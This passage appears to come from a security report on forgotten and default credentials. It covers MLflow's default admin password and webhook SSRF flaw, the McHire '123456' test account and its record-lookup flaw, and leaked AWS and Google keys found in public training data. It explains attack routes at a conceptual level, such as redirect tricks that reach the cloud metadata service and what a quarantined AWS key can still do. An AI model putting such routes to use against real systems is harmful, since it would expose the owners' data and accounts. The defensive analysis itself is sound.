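| 3.7.0, password changed | No | Yes |
| 3.16.0, login newly switched on, password never changed | Yes | No |
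| 3.18.0, upgraded with an old account whose password nobody changed | Very probably | No |
| 3.18.0, login newly switched on | No, unless the operator's own file contains it | No |
| 3.18.0, login never switched on | There is no login | No |

The startup warning has a similar gap. According to Gopinath, it appears when the configuration file contains the default password. If Tom responds by editing the file, the warning will disappear, but the account in the database will keep the old password. He has to change the password of the account itself. He should also check the list of users for administrators he didn't create.

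The new password has to be hard to guess, because MLflow's login page allows unlimited attempts. In October 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Weak Password Requirements Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed that MLflow accepted weak passwords. MLflow corrected this, but did not apply its password rules to password changes until version 3.17.0, a year later. Until then, an operator who followed the manual and replaced the default could have chosen a password almost as easy to guess.

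### Why the flaw scores both 7.3 and 9.8

The Zero Day Initiative scored the flaw's severity at 9.8, and the software company Red Hat scored it at 7.3, according to the full record reproduced by GCVE (2026). OSV shows both scores, with 9.8 in its entry for Python packages and 7.3 in its *CVE-2026-2635* (2026).

Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the score measures how easy an attack is. Here the two agree that an attacker can work over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without help from a user, which yields 3.89 points. The rest measures the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

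impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

A rating of "high" counts as 0.56 and "low" as 0.22. The Zero Day Initiative rated all three "high", which gives an impact of 5.87. Red Hat rated all three "low", which gives 3.37. Adding the 3.89 points to each and rounding up gives scores of 9.8 and 7.3.

Red Hat says the attacker's code runs with the rights of the MLflow program, while the Zero Day Initiative says it runs with the administrator's. That may be why Red Hat expects less harm, but the record includes no reasons. The higher score fits MLflow's own account of what an administrator can do. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also judged the technical impact to be "total". NVD's *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, had no score from NIST by July 2026 that could have settled the disagreement.

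Neither score accounts for how many servers have the module enabled with the old password. As of February 2026, CISA knew of no exploitation, and in October a statistical forecast in the GCVE record put the chance of an attack within a month at about 1.2%. Both may understate exploitation, because break-ins with a valid password are hard to notice.

### Whose job is it to change the password?

The maintainers told Gopinath, "We don't consider this a remote vulnerability." In their view, an operator is exposed only after turning on the login and ignoring the documented way to set a password. They objected in particular to the part of the 9.8 score based on an attacker without privileges, because the mistake has to come from the administrator who installs the server.

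Gopinath replied that this confuses what the operator must do with what the attacker needs. He is right about the scoring. Under the CVSS rules, assessors are to assume that the software is in its vulnerable configuration, and an attacker who finds MLflow in that state needs no account.

Responsibility is harder to settle than the score. The manual did warn operators, and anyone who runs a server has to make some decisions about its security. A preset password is also useful because it lets newcomers try the login quickly and gives automated tests a known credential. But the person who installs an experiment tracker is often a data scientist who wants to train a model, and the server works just as well if they don't change the password. As noted earlier, MITRE gives only a moderate rating to remedies that depend on the administrator.

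Warnings about default credentials are also weak, because users can dismiss them. MLflow 3.8.0, which was supposed to have fixed the default password, introduced a default passphrase, which presumably protects the stored provider keys. The notes for MLflow 3.10.1 mention a security banner about the gateway's default passphrase and a change that makes the browser remember when a user has dismissed the banner.

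The case for a secure default is stronger here because operators already had to set a secret key, which protects web forms against forged requests, before starting the login module. Asking for a password at the same time would have added one line to the instructions. In September the maintainers removed the default password even though this could stop existing setups from working, and listed the removal as a breaking change.

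### Three designs without a shared password

A server can refuse to start until the operator has chosen a password. In MLflow 3.17.0, a server with the login module now refuses to start if the form-protection key is missing. In an automated deployment, a script has to supply the password before the server starts. Community Charts' *authentication configuration*, a guide to installing MLflow on Kubernetes, tells the operator to put the password in a Kubernetes secret, a separate store for sensitive values. The extra work is small, but scripts that relied on the old default fail after an upgrade until someone repairs them.

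This design can't ensure that operators choose a strong password. The same guide warns against writing passwords into configuration files, yet its sample configuration contains the placeholder "your-secure-password". Operators who paste the sample unchanged will again share the same password. A server that rejects well-known placeholders would prevent this.

Alternatively, the software can generate a random password for each installation, as Jupyter does with its login token, so the operator can't choose a bad one. Someone still has to find the password, though, and servers often print it in a log that many colleagues can read. If several copies of a server start together, they all need the same password. A container that loses its disk on every restart would lose its user database and generate a new password, which would break every program that had stored the old one. These are small problems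 for a single notebook server, but a team that starts dozens of trackers by script would rather choose the passwords itself and keep them in a secret store.

The third design keeps a preset password but forces a change at the first login. It suits automated deployment worst, because training jobs may send results for weeks before anyone logs in. Until the password is changed, the server must either reject those jobs or accept them with the published password. The first person to log in may also be a stranger, who then chooses the new password and locks the owner out.

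For MLflow, refusing to start seems the best fit, given that its operators already have to supply one secret. Other products have made different choices:

- Prefect, which schedules data and training jobs, has no user accounts in its self-hosted server, according to an answer in its help forum. The operator sets one login string, which every client must send. Nobody can look it up in a manual, but everyone shares it, as with Ray's cluster token. An operator who never sets the string has no login, as with MLflow.
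- MarkLogic, an older database product, asks for the administrator's name and password during installation. It gives a random password to a second built-in account, which has no permissions.

### Laws and official guidance

Most legal bans on default passwords concern devices. Since April 2024, British law has required the makers of internet-connected consumer products to give each product a unique password or let the user choose one. The rule doesn't apply to a program that a company downloads to its own server.

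The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and requires products to have a secure default configuration. Its main duties are due to take effect in December 2027. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties than manufacturers. A free copy of MLflow may therefore not have to meet the full requirements, but a company that sells a product built on it would.

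The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged manufacturers in December 2023 to stop shipping products with default passwords. It suggested a unique setup password for each installation, or one that stops working once setup is complete. That advice would fit MLflow well, but it is voluntary.

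## The McHire test account left open since 2019

McHire is the recruitment service that Paradox.ai, a company that sells hiring chatbots, runs for McDonald's. One of its test accounts had the username "123456" and the password "123456", which still worked about six years after they were set. In mid-2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in with them and found that they could read other people's job applications.

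### From a job application to a staff login

Applicants on McHire chat with a bot called Olivia, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts, then directs them to take a personality test. According to Carroll and Curry's account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh, 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the service. The two researchers became interested in it after reading Reddit complaints about the bot's nonsensical answers.

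The researchers began by applying for a job and trying to manipulate the bot through the chat, but it seemed to have only preset replies. They found nothing else of interest on the applicants' side of the site, so they looked at the sign-in page for restaurant owners. That page directs McDonald's users to single sign-on, one company login for many services, but it also had a smaller link to a login for "Paradox team members". The researchers entered "123456" as both username and password and got in. They mention no earlier guesses, so a lock after several failed attempts probably wouldn't have stopped them.

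They were now administrators of a test restaurant whose listed staff all worked for Paradox. They could see McHire as a manager would, but they had not yet reached any real applicant's data. They then applied for one of the restaurant's jobs and opened their application from the manager's side. The page fetched it from Paradox's server by its number, 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant.

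Carroll and Curry couldn't find a public contact for reporting flaws, so they emailed whoever they could. They reached both companies at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2025, and the login stopped working an hour and 45 minutes later. Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems.

### What each fault allowed on its own

The password was an authentication failure, because anyone who guessed it could log in as a Paradox tester. The second fault was an authorisation failure, because the server returned any record a user requested by number without checking that it belonged to a restaurant the user managed. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

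The weak login alone would have let a stranger run the test restaurant, read its test applications and learn the names of some Paradox employees. Those names might have helped someone plan a further attack, but the login would not have exposed real applicants' data.

The missing check was much more serious than the weak password. According to ian.sh, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited it. A manager at one restaurant, or a thief with that manager's login, could have read applications to all the others. Single sign-on would not have prevented this, because managers are allowed to log in. The weak password extended the same access to people with no connection to McDonald's or Paradox.

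According to the researchers, an attacker needs a McHire account. Their description is more reliable on this point than Knutsson's Fox News article, which calls the interface "unauthenticated", a term that would mean nobody needed the password.

The test account was meant to manage only one invented restaurant, a sensible limit that the server didn't enforce. Least privilege works only if the software checks permissions on every request. Long random record numbers would have made other job applications harder to find, but anyone who learned a number could still have opened the record.

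Repairing the interface mattered more than disabling the test account. If Paradox had only disabled the account, every manager could still have exploited the flaw, whereas the repair alone would have limited a stranger to the test restaurant. The password was easier to find than the flaw, since anyone reviewing the list of accounts could have spotted it. The researchers needed both the password and the flaw. SC Media's *McDonald's 'McHire' chatbot records accessed via '123456' password* cites IBM figures for 2024 in which valid credentials and flaws in public-facing applications tied as the most common ways into a victim's systems, with valid credentials involved in nearly a third of intrusions.

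### What the figure of 64 million counts

The researchers took the figure of 64 million from the number on their test application. They assumed that applications were numbered upwards from the first and that the lower numbers still led to records, but they tried only a few. A person who applied to three restaurants may have three records, so the figure doesn't give the number of people. Their write-up's title refers to 64 million applications, but its text refers to 64 million applicants, which goes further than their evidence.

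Paradox also disputes the word "applications". Its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), published on 9 July, describes the records as chat interactions and says that most were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. If there were about 64 million records, nearly 32 million could still have held personal data.

The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Seven records are too few to contradict Paradox's claim. Even if only half of all records held personal data, a random draw of seven would include five or more such records about 23% of the time. The researchers also had no reason to draw at random, as they only wanted to confirm the flaw.

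The two sides also describe the contents of the records differently. Paradox stresses that the records exposed no Social Security numbers. Carroll and Curry list postal addresses, everything an applicant had entered in the forms, and a token that let its holder log in as the applicant and read the original messages. Paradox doesn't mention the tokens in its statement. A criminal could have used these details to pose as a recruiter, and people waiting to hear from McDonald's would have had little reason to be suspicious.

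Paradox says it is confident from its records that only the researchers entered the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. Outsiders can't check this claim, which depends on complete login records for six years. It also covers only the test account, and someone with an ordinary manager's login could have exploited the missing check without using that account. Knutsson reports that Paradox's investigation found no sign of large-scale copying, but a few improper lookups would be much harder to distinguish from managers' daily work.

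No one is known to have published any of the data. SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* carries a note that its editors changed the title because no information had leaked online.

### How a test account outlives its test

Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* dates the account to 2019, and Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted there, says Paradox created it for internal quality checks. Knutsson dates it to before 2019. Paradox gives only the year of the last login.

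Whichever date is correct, the account dates from when McHire was small. Paradox (2019) announced the service's launch on 30 September 2019, after a pilot in a limited number of restaurants, and planned to offer it to more franchisees over the following months. A weak password put few applicants at risk at that stage, but the account stayed unchanged as the service grew.

Test accounts are easily left open. Suppose Tom, the bakery company's administrator, creates a user called "test" in the experiment tracker to check what a new colleague would see. He picks a simple password because two other people will help with the check. They finish by Friday, but the account has no end date, so the tracker never disables it. It also has no named owner, so it won't come up when somebody leaves the company. Tom could delete it in a minute, but he would see no benefit, and someone might still be using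 it.

Later security improvements can easily miss a dormant account. Paradox says that it tightened its password standards after creating the McHire account but never updated this password. Many systems apply a new password rule only when somebody next sets a password, and nobody was using this account. Paradox also told Krebs on Security (2025) that it had required single sign-on with a second factor since 2020, but the staff page still accepted a username and password alone in 2025. A company that introduces single sign-on also has to close the old login, or any accounts it hasn't moved across will keep working. Any of the usual inactivity limits would have shut this account down years earlier.

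The researchers and several news outlets call "123456" a default credential. Paradox calls it a "legacy password", and there is no evidence that it came with every copy of the product, as MLflow's default password did. Attackers could guess it because it is common. In a 2023 study by the security firm Outpost24, cited by SC Media, it ranked second to "admin" among weak passwords in stolen administrator logins.

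Several experts told Communications of the ACM that default passwords often survive a handover. Temi Adebambo, security chief at Microsoft Gaming, recalled that consultants used a product's default password during installation so that the whole team could log in, and expected the customer to change it afterwards. This explanation doesn't fit McHire well, because Paradox went on running the service and the account was for its own staff. Smales blames Paradox's access management, though he thinks McDonald's should have demanded proof before the launch that no such credentials remained. McDonald's could also have asked for a list of every account that could log in without its single sign-on, where an account named "123456" would have been easy to notice.

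### Why reviews missed it and what changed

Paradox (2019) announced on 19 February that it had passed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II security audits. McHire launched seven months later, so the audits may have predated the account. When Krebs asked how a company with such a password had passed them, Paradox replied that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. It said it had since changed this and updated its password requirements several times.

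The McHire test account stayed open for six years after 2019. Ermis Catevatis, a security architect quoted by Communications of the ACM, says established standards, including the two Paradox had passed, call for companies to regularly review who has access and remove unused accounts. But auditors often check a sample from a list the company supplies, so if the test account was missing from Paradox's list, they had little chance of finding it.

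Paradox also hired penetration testers, and says none of them found the flaw in the interface. Krebs takes this to mean that they missed the test account as well. An automated scanner can easily overlook such a flaw because the server returns a normal, well-formed record, and a tester has to notice that it belongs to somebody else's restaurant. Testers may also be limited to an agreed set of pages and accounts, and Paradox's statement doesn't describe what its tests covered. Carroll and Curry chose their own targets and needed only a few hours.

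After disabling the account and repairing the interface, Paradox promised a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and an easy way to contact its security team. Knutsson lists both as done, while Communications of the ACM found no sign of either. The company's statement did include an email address for the security team, but it is unclear whether the bounty began.

Both measures make it easier for outsiders to report a flaw, but neither gives Paradox a list of its own forgotten accounts. Paradox also promised the researchers that it would review its systems for other ways in, which could produce such a list if the review includes old accounts. The software company Workday (2025) completed its purchase of Paradox on 1 October and so took over whatever accounts remained.

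### The passwords stolen from a developer

On 17 July 2025, eight days after Paradox's statement, Krebs on Security reported a separate problem. At the end of June, malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the personal device of a longtime Paradox developer in Vietnam. Most were weak or differed only slightly from one another. At some point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for several large customers' Paradox accounts, including those of Pepsi, Lockheed Martin and the retailer Lowe's.

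Krebs points out that modern tools can crack a seven-digit password almost instantly. This applies to an attacker who has stolen a database of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on their own machine. Trying all ten million combinations on a login page, at one guess per second, would take nearly four months. In this case the malware took the passwords themselves, so a longer one would not have helped. Reusing passwords was more dangerous, because one stolen password could have opened several customers' accounts.

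Paradox confirmed the theft but said that few of the passwords still worked, and that most were on the device only because the developer had moved the contents of a password manager from an old computer. However, the stolen data also included the developer's login for Paradox's single sign-on, with a password that seemed to contain the date June 2025. It also included a cookie for the same service, a small file that keeps a user logged in, marked as valid until December. Like the session token in the Bybit theft, the cookie might have got a thief past the second factor, though the service can reject a cookie before its marked date. Someone had also recently offered to sell remote access to the developer's device. Similar malware had infected another Paradox employee's computer at the end of 2024 and stolen GitHub credentials.

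These thefts have no known link to the McHire account, whose password the researchers guessed. Krebs doesn't report that anyone used the stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts, so his findings don't contradict Paradox's claim that the McHire incident affected only one customer.

Someone at Paradox had also used the same short, numeric password for multiple other customers, which weakens the company's description of "123456" as an isolated oversight. Those customers' passwords may all have been years old and no longer valid, as the company suggests, but until June 2025 it could have said the same of "123456". To settle the matter, Paradox would have to disclose how many other accounts still accepted a password without a second factor at that time.

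## Old AWS keys in public training data

Files that anyone can download contain thousands of working AWS access keys. The secret part of a key is forty random characters long, so nobody will guess it the way Carroll and Curry guessed McHire's six-digit password. Typically a developer wrote a key into a program and published the code, and somebody later collected that code with millions of other files to train language models. Truffle Security, which makes the leaked-secret scanner TruffleHog, published two studies in 2026 of how many such keys still work and what they give access to.

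### Two scans by one company

The first study covered Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for public download. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes how Truffle Security copied all 7.6 petabytes of the site's public datasets. TruffleHog searched the files for text that looked like a credential and tried each candidate on the service that had issued it. It found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of some 815,000 datasets, so the true number may be higher.

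The credentials included 11,496 keys for AI models, 8,594 database logins, 8,557 keys for Google service accounts and 3,343 AWS keys. Another 787 were tokens for Hugging Face itself. Of these, 237 allowed changes to what their owners had published there, so a thief could have replaced a model with a doctored one. The researchers say they read none of the stored data, only metadata such as the size of a database.

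The second study, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, appeared on 19 August 2026. It starts from 64,024 AWS keys that had surfaced since August 2022 in public code, datasets, software packages and build logs. Every key worked when the company's scanners first found it. On 10 August 2026 the company rechecked the 10,616 keys for which it had complete credentials, and 88% still worked.

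Truffle Security counted 768 working keys that gave full control of a company's AWS account. Of these, 526 were root keys and 242 belonged to IAM users (identities inside an account) with AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made policy that allows everything. Truffle Security also found 130 working root keys for accounts that manage a whole organisation, which an intruder could use to reach every member account.

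Hugging Face was the largest source in the second study, with 8,482 AWS keys. This count is cumulative, which is why it exceeds the 3,343 from the single scan.

### How one leak becomes a thousand copies

Suppose a developer writes an AWS key into a training script and publishes the script on GitHub. She deletes the file the next day, but GitHub keeps earlier versions, so the key is still in the project's history. She can erase it there too, with some effort, but by then a program may have copied the script into The Stack, a huge collection of public code for training models. Other people filter that collection, for example by keeping only the Python files, and publish the results as new datasets. Each dataset that includes her script also contains the key, and each may have thousands of downloads.

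Ayrey reports that 44% of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in ten or more. Nearly all of the most widely copied ones had passed through a few large collections of code, web pages or chats. The Stack and its offshoots contained 51,571 working credentials.

Developers can also leak keys without publishing code, by pasting them into chatbot conversations that later become public. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation ended up in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and from there the key reached 1,131 datasets. An AWS key tied to a Brazilian lending company leaked in much the same way, through a different chat collection.

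Deleting the original file leaves these copies in place, but disabling the key makes them all useless because AWS then refuses it. Only the key's owner or AWS can disable it, and the warnings often go to someone else. Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on public uploads and emails the uploader when it finds a working secret, but every cloud key that the researchers could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. The publisher can remove the key from the dataset, which prevents further copies, but can't disable it and may not know whose it is.

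Models trained on this data may also retain parts of it. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) found that two code models could reproduce cryptocurrency addresses even though their makers had tried to remove secrets from the training data. Because such an address is not a password, the result is better evidence that the filters missed some data than that models can reproduce working keys.

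### What the age of a key can tell

Truffle Security could not see directly which keys were dormant, so it looked at the keys' age, whether newer keys had succeeded them, and how much the accounts spent. Each figure covers a different group of keys, because Truffle could use a key to look up only what that key's permissions allowed.

| Finding | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Root keys | 16.6% | All 64,024 keys, when first found |
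| Still working on 10 August 2026 | 88% | 10,616 keys with complete credentials |
| Median age | 1,831 days | 2,903 working keys that could look up their creation date |
| No newer key beside the old one | 86% | The same 2,903 keys |
| Users with AdministratorAccess | 84% | 1,157 users whose policies the researchers could list |
| Accounts with a budget alert | 9.5% | 2,754 keys that could read budgets |
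| Median spending in July 2026 | $0.03 | 1,059 keys that could read costs |

The median age is just over five years, and the oldest key was more than 17 years old. However, the sample includes only keys that still worked. It leaves out leaked keys that their owners quickly disabled, so the median is a poor guide to how long a typical leaked key lasts. Age is also measured from the key's creation, which may have been long before the leak.

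*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), a later Truffle Security study, measured exposure more directly. Researchers searched The Stack v3, an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public code projects, and tested in July 2026 whether the credentials they found still worked. They dated each leak by the last change to the file. The median working credential had been public for at least 784 days, a little over two years. The sample includes all kinds of credentials, not only AWS keys, and leaves out those that owners had already disabled.

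AWS lets a user have two access keys at once, so the owner can add a new one before removing the old one. In 398 of the 2,903 cases there was a newer key, which suggests that somebody began a replacement and never finished it. Truffle Security concludes that the owners of the other 86% never replaced their keys. That is probably right for most, but some may have moved their programs to a role and left the key behind. The 86% figure also doesn't show how rare replacement is in general, because an owner who replaced a key and deleted the old one can't appear in the sample.

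A five-year-old key that nobody has replaced may still be in daily use. Marek's key, which the bakery company's sales import uses every night, would fit this description. A key's age and lack of a replacement are therefore good evidence that nobody maintains it, but weaker evidence that nobody uses it.

### Accounts that cost three cents

The spending figures are the best evidence of disuse. Half of the accounts whose costs the researchers could see spent three cents or less in July 2026. An account with that bill can't be running much and may only be storing a few old files. Truffle Security describes the typical leaked key as giving access to an abandoned experiment.

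An old AWS key goes unnoticed because nothing prompts its owner to think about it. AWS charges for storage and computing but not for the key itself, and the key has no expiry date, so nobody has to renew it. Many owners of small accounts check them only when a bill seems wrong, so a three-cent bill doesn't prompt them to look.

A root key for an idle AWS account can still start machines or switch on a model service, and AWS will charge the owner. The account is therefore useful to a thief who wants to resell model access, even if it contains nothing of value.

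A budget alert would help, since almost any real use of an idle account would trigger it, but few of the accounts had one. Among those that did, the median limit was $8, which Truffle Security says is typical of people trying out AWS's free offers. The owner of a forgotten experiment may also have changed jobs or email addresses since, and so never see the alert.

Fifty of the accounts spent more than $1,000 in July, and nine of those spent more than $10,000, which raised the average for the whole group to nearly $400. The keys to these fifty accounts may well open systems that companies rely on. The study does not report the ages of these keys separately, so it is unclear whether they were particularly old.

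### How many of the keys belong to administrators

Truffle Security writes that most leaked IAM users "in this set" are administrators. The set is the 1,157 users whose policies it could list, out of 7,590 whose keys still worked, and 976 of them (84%) were administrators. An administrator can normally list its own policies, but a user with permission only to read one storage folder normally can't, so the set should include nearly all the administrators and leave out most of the other users. If it does, administrators make up only about 13% of the 7,590. The company says its counts are exact but warns that its rates are only directional.

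The same bias affects the company keys. The researchers identified owners partly from the account's contact details, which root keys and users with broad permissions can read. This helps explain why 768 of the 817 keys they linked to businesses gave full control. Companies may have leaked many narrower keys that nobody could attribute to them, so the count of 768 serious cases doesn't show that 94% of all leaked company keys are this powerful.

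Truffle Security released the second study alongside a new product that shows what a leaked AWS key can reach, so the company had a commercial reason to emphasize powerful keys. It also withholds the keys and their owners' names, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from repeating the count.

Some of its figures are based more on assumptions than on measurement. Ayrey estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the 768 leaked OpenAI and Anthropic keys (the AWS count is also 768, by coincidence). He assumes a monthly limit of $100 per key, the lowest tier for accounts with billing. But the researchers never used the keys and don't know which accounts had billing set up, so the real total could be lower or higher.

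### Independent counts of leaked secrets

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in public apps on Hugging Face and two other sites where people can try out models. *Your Space is My Zone* examined about 970,000 apps and found 3,418 different tokens written into the code or software images of 4,846 of them, even though Hugging Face scans for secrets.

About 0.5% of the apps contained a token, compared with about 0.7% of the datasets in Truffle Security's first scan. However, Truffle Security counted credentials that still worked, while Gu and colleagues counted tokens that a scanning tool had recognised. This difference can matter because automated detections can be wrong. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues' software flagged 936 apps that seemed to write secrets into publicly readable logs, but the researchers confirmed only 94 of the 500 they checked by hand.

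The same kind of copying also spread an access token belonging to the hosting company Replicate. One of the company's official apps contained the token, which turned up in the software images of 76 other apps whose developers had done nothing careless with it themselves.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) separates vendors' counts of leaked secrets from peer-reviewed evidence. According to one such count, developers added nearly 24 million secrets to public GitHub projects in 2024, which the paper takes only as a sign that the supply is large. It also cites earlier research that found many secrets leaked on GitHub remained valid long after they were published. That research supports Truffle Security's main finding, that owners often leave leaked keys working, better than it supports any of the exact percentages.

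### Why AWS leaves leaked keys working

AWS looks for its customers' keys in public places. When it finds one that belongs to an IAM user, it attaches a quarantine policy that denies the user a list of actions. These denials override any permissions the user has, including administrator permissions. The key still works for everything else.

The current version, which AWS last edited in March 2026, mainly blocks actions that cost money or help an intruder keep access. A quarantined user can't start new virtual machines, create users or access keys, or run models on Bedrock. The policy also blocks reading and deleting files in storage buckets. AWS has extended the list over time, and Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reported that AWS added about 29 actions in October 2024.

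An intruder can still do a lot with a quarantined key if it had broad permissions to begin with. Corey Quinn, a specialist in AWS costs, reviewed the quarantine policy in a column for The Register, reposted by ThreatCluster as *AWS security makes an inscrutable choice*. He found that a quarantined key could still take on other roles in the account, read stored secrets, stop the audit log and delete backups. The first of these is the most serious, because the quarantine doesn't apply to the new role. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that this is one practitioner's reading of a published policy and that nobody has demonstrated the attacks. Convective, a consultancy, described several of the same gaps as still open on 9 October 2026, in *5 Things AWS Key Quarantine Won't Do When Your Key Leaks*.

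AWS says it wants to reduce the risk without disrupting customers' production systems. If it disabled Marek's key, the bakery company's sales import would fail that night, and Tom might not know why. AWS therefore restricts the key, notifies the customer through its dashboard, by email and with a support case, and leaves the customer to replace the key. After the second study, an AWS spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, that AWS notifies affected customers whenever it learns of exposed keys and investigates all reports. The spokesperson did not dispute Truffle Security's numbers.

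Quinn thinks AWS has made the wrong choice. He argues that disabling a key may break a customer's programs until somebody replaces it, but a criminal with a working key can do far worse. He is probably right about keys with broad permissions, but if a key can only write to one folder, an outage may well do more harm than misuse of the key. AWS can't easily tell from outside how much a customer depends on a key.

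That defence gets weaker with time. Truffle Security found the quarantine policy on 929 IAM users whose keys still worked. Of these, 112 had the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners have had at least three years to act. According to AWS, that version dates from August 2020 and has not changed since. AWS launched Bedrock in 2023, so the policy can't name it and by itself wouldn't stop a thief from running models there. AWS could disable quarantined keys after a deadline, perhaps a few months for keys in regular use and much less for those unused for a year.

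The quarantine also complicates the figure of 768. The researchers could list the policies of only 1,157 users. The administrators and quarantined users they counted add up to 748 more than that, so if they saw the quarantine only on those 1,157 users, at least 748 of the 976 administrators must also have been in quarantine. Some of the 242 company administrators may therefore have had less than full control. This doesn't apply to the 526 root keys, because AWS can attach the policy to users, groups and roles but not to the root user.

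### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

A forgotten key can also become more powerful while unused. For over a decade, Google told developers that its API keys for services such as Maps were not secret. The keys identified a customer's project for billing, and developers followed Google's instructions to paste them into the code of public web pages.

Suppose Tom put such a key on the bakery company's website three years ago to show a map of the shops. This year Ines switches on the API for Gemini, Google's language model, in the same Google Cloud project to try it out. Unless Tom restricted the key to Maps, it now works for Gemini too. Any visitor to the site can copy the key, run models at the company's expense and read files that Ines has uploaded to Gemini. Neither she nor Tom has changed the key, and Google sends no warning.

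In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Truffle Security had found 2,863 working keys of this kind in a large archive of web pages from November 2025. One had been on one of Google's own public websites since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Google at first replied that this was intended behaviour. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, it reclassified the report as a bug, and in January 2026 it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation. Some customers had already received large bills because of it. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer's Reddit post about $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. Another developer told Truffle Security about a $1 million bill. Both figures come from the victims' own accounts.

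The Gemini API has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026. New keys from Google's AI Studio belong to a service account and work only with Gemini by default, and Google scheduled the Gemini API to stop accepting any older keys in September 2026. After that, a Maps key on a web page can be harmless again.

AWS administrator keys gain powers in a similar way, though by design. AdministratorAccess covers every service, including those that AWS adds later, so a key created in 2019 for a small experiment can now run Bedrock models that didn't exist then. A review in 2019 would have found nothing about models. Tom would have to review old keys again whenever somebody enables a new service, and on AWS even that isn't enough, because a thief with an administrator key can enable services too.

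Since 7 May 2026, Google has also blocked unrestricted Gemini API keys that have been dormant for an extended period, a step AWS has avoided. Owners of blocked keys have to create a new key or use a restricted one. This can break a program that runs once a year, but such programs are rare and their owners can fix them in minutes, whereas a thief can use a forgotten key for as long as it works.

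## Cloud roles attached to machine learning servers

A program that gets temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service has no stored key that could leak into a training dataset. But an attacker who can make the server request a credential may receive it too. In August 2026, attackers tried this on MLflow servers using the flaw CVE-2026-64849.

### How a server gets its credential

Suppose the bakery company runs its MLflow tracker on a machine rented from AWS, and the tracker has to save finished models in the storage bucket. Tom attaches a role to the machine. From then on, MLflow gets access to the bucket in four steps:

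1. MLflow sends a web request to the metadata service, at an address that works only from the machine itself.
2. The metadata service returns a temporary credential for the role.
3. MLflow uses the credential to sign its request to the bucket, and AWS checks whether the role allows the request.
4. Before the credential expires, MLflow fetches a new one.

The metadata service requires no password. A password would have to be stored on the machine, where an intruder could steal it like any other key. Instead, the service is protected because outsiders can't reach its address. In AWS's original version, a single plain request is enough to retrieve data from it, as the security company Security Arsenal explains.

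Many web programs fetch addresses that their users supply, such as to preview a link or import a picture. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gives such a program an address that the server can reach but the attacker can't. The attacker doesn't need to run any code on the server. If the program displays the reply, the attacker can read a credential from the metadata service and use it on their own computer until it expires.

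### The webhook flaw in MLflow

MLflow can notify other programs of changes to its model registry through webhooks, which are messages sent to a web address that a user has registered. Ines might use one to notify the forecasting program that a new model is ready. She can also send a test message, and MLflow will show her the reply. Endor Labs' *MLflow*, which reprints the project's advisory, describes how an attacker could use this test to read replies from inside the victim's network.

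MLflow had checked webhook addresses since version 3.10.0 and rejected any that led to a private network or a metadata service. But it checked only the address the user had registered. An attacker could register their own public website and have it redirect to the metadata service, and MLflow would follow the redirect without checking the new address. The attacker could also use a domain name that pointed to a permitted address during the check and to an internal one moments later.

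The default server accepted these requests from strangers because the permission check for webhooks is part of MLflow's optional login module. The official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), describes the test function as "unauthenticated" without qualification. According to a later, more exact description carried by the security company Rapid7 (2026), the flaw affects versions from 3.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.15.0, and an attacker needs valid credentials if the login is on. On those versions, the published administrator password would work if nobody had changed it.

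MLflow's developers have repaired the webhook function several times. Older versions did not check addresses at all, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) recorded in May. Version 3.15.0 checks the address of each connection as the server opens it, including connections that follow redirects. Version 3.16.0, released in September, closed four more gaps through which an internal address written in IPv6 format could pass the check. Red Hat describes another route, through MLflow's model gateway, which never used the check. Any user with a login, even a read-only one, could have used it to contact internal addresses.

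These repairs all depend on the developers finding every route to the metadata service. An operator who can't be sure of this can still limit what a stolen credential can access.

### What happened in August

The first finder reported the flaw privately on 12 June 2026, and a second described it in a public post on 26 June. MLflow had fixed it by the release of version 3.15.1, which Releasebot dates to 3 August. The CVE record appeared on 17 August, and Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attacks began within hours. On 19 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and urged federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks.

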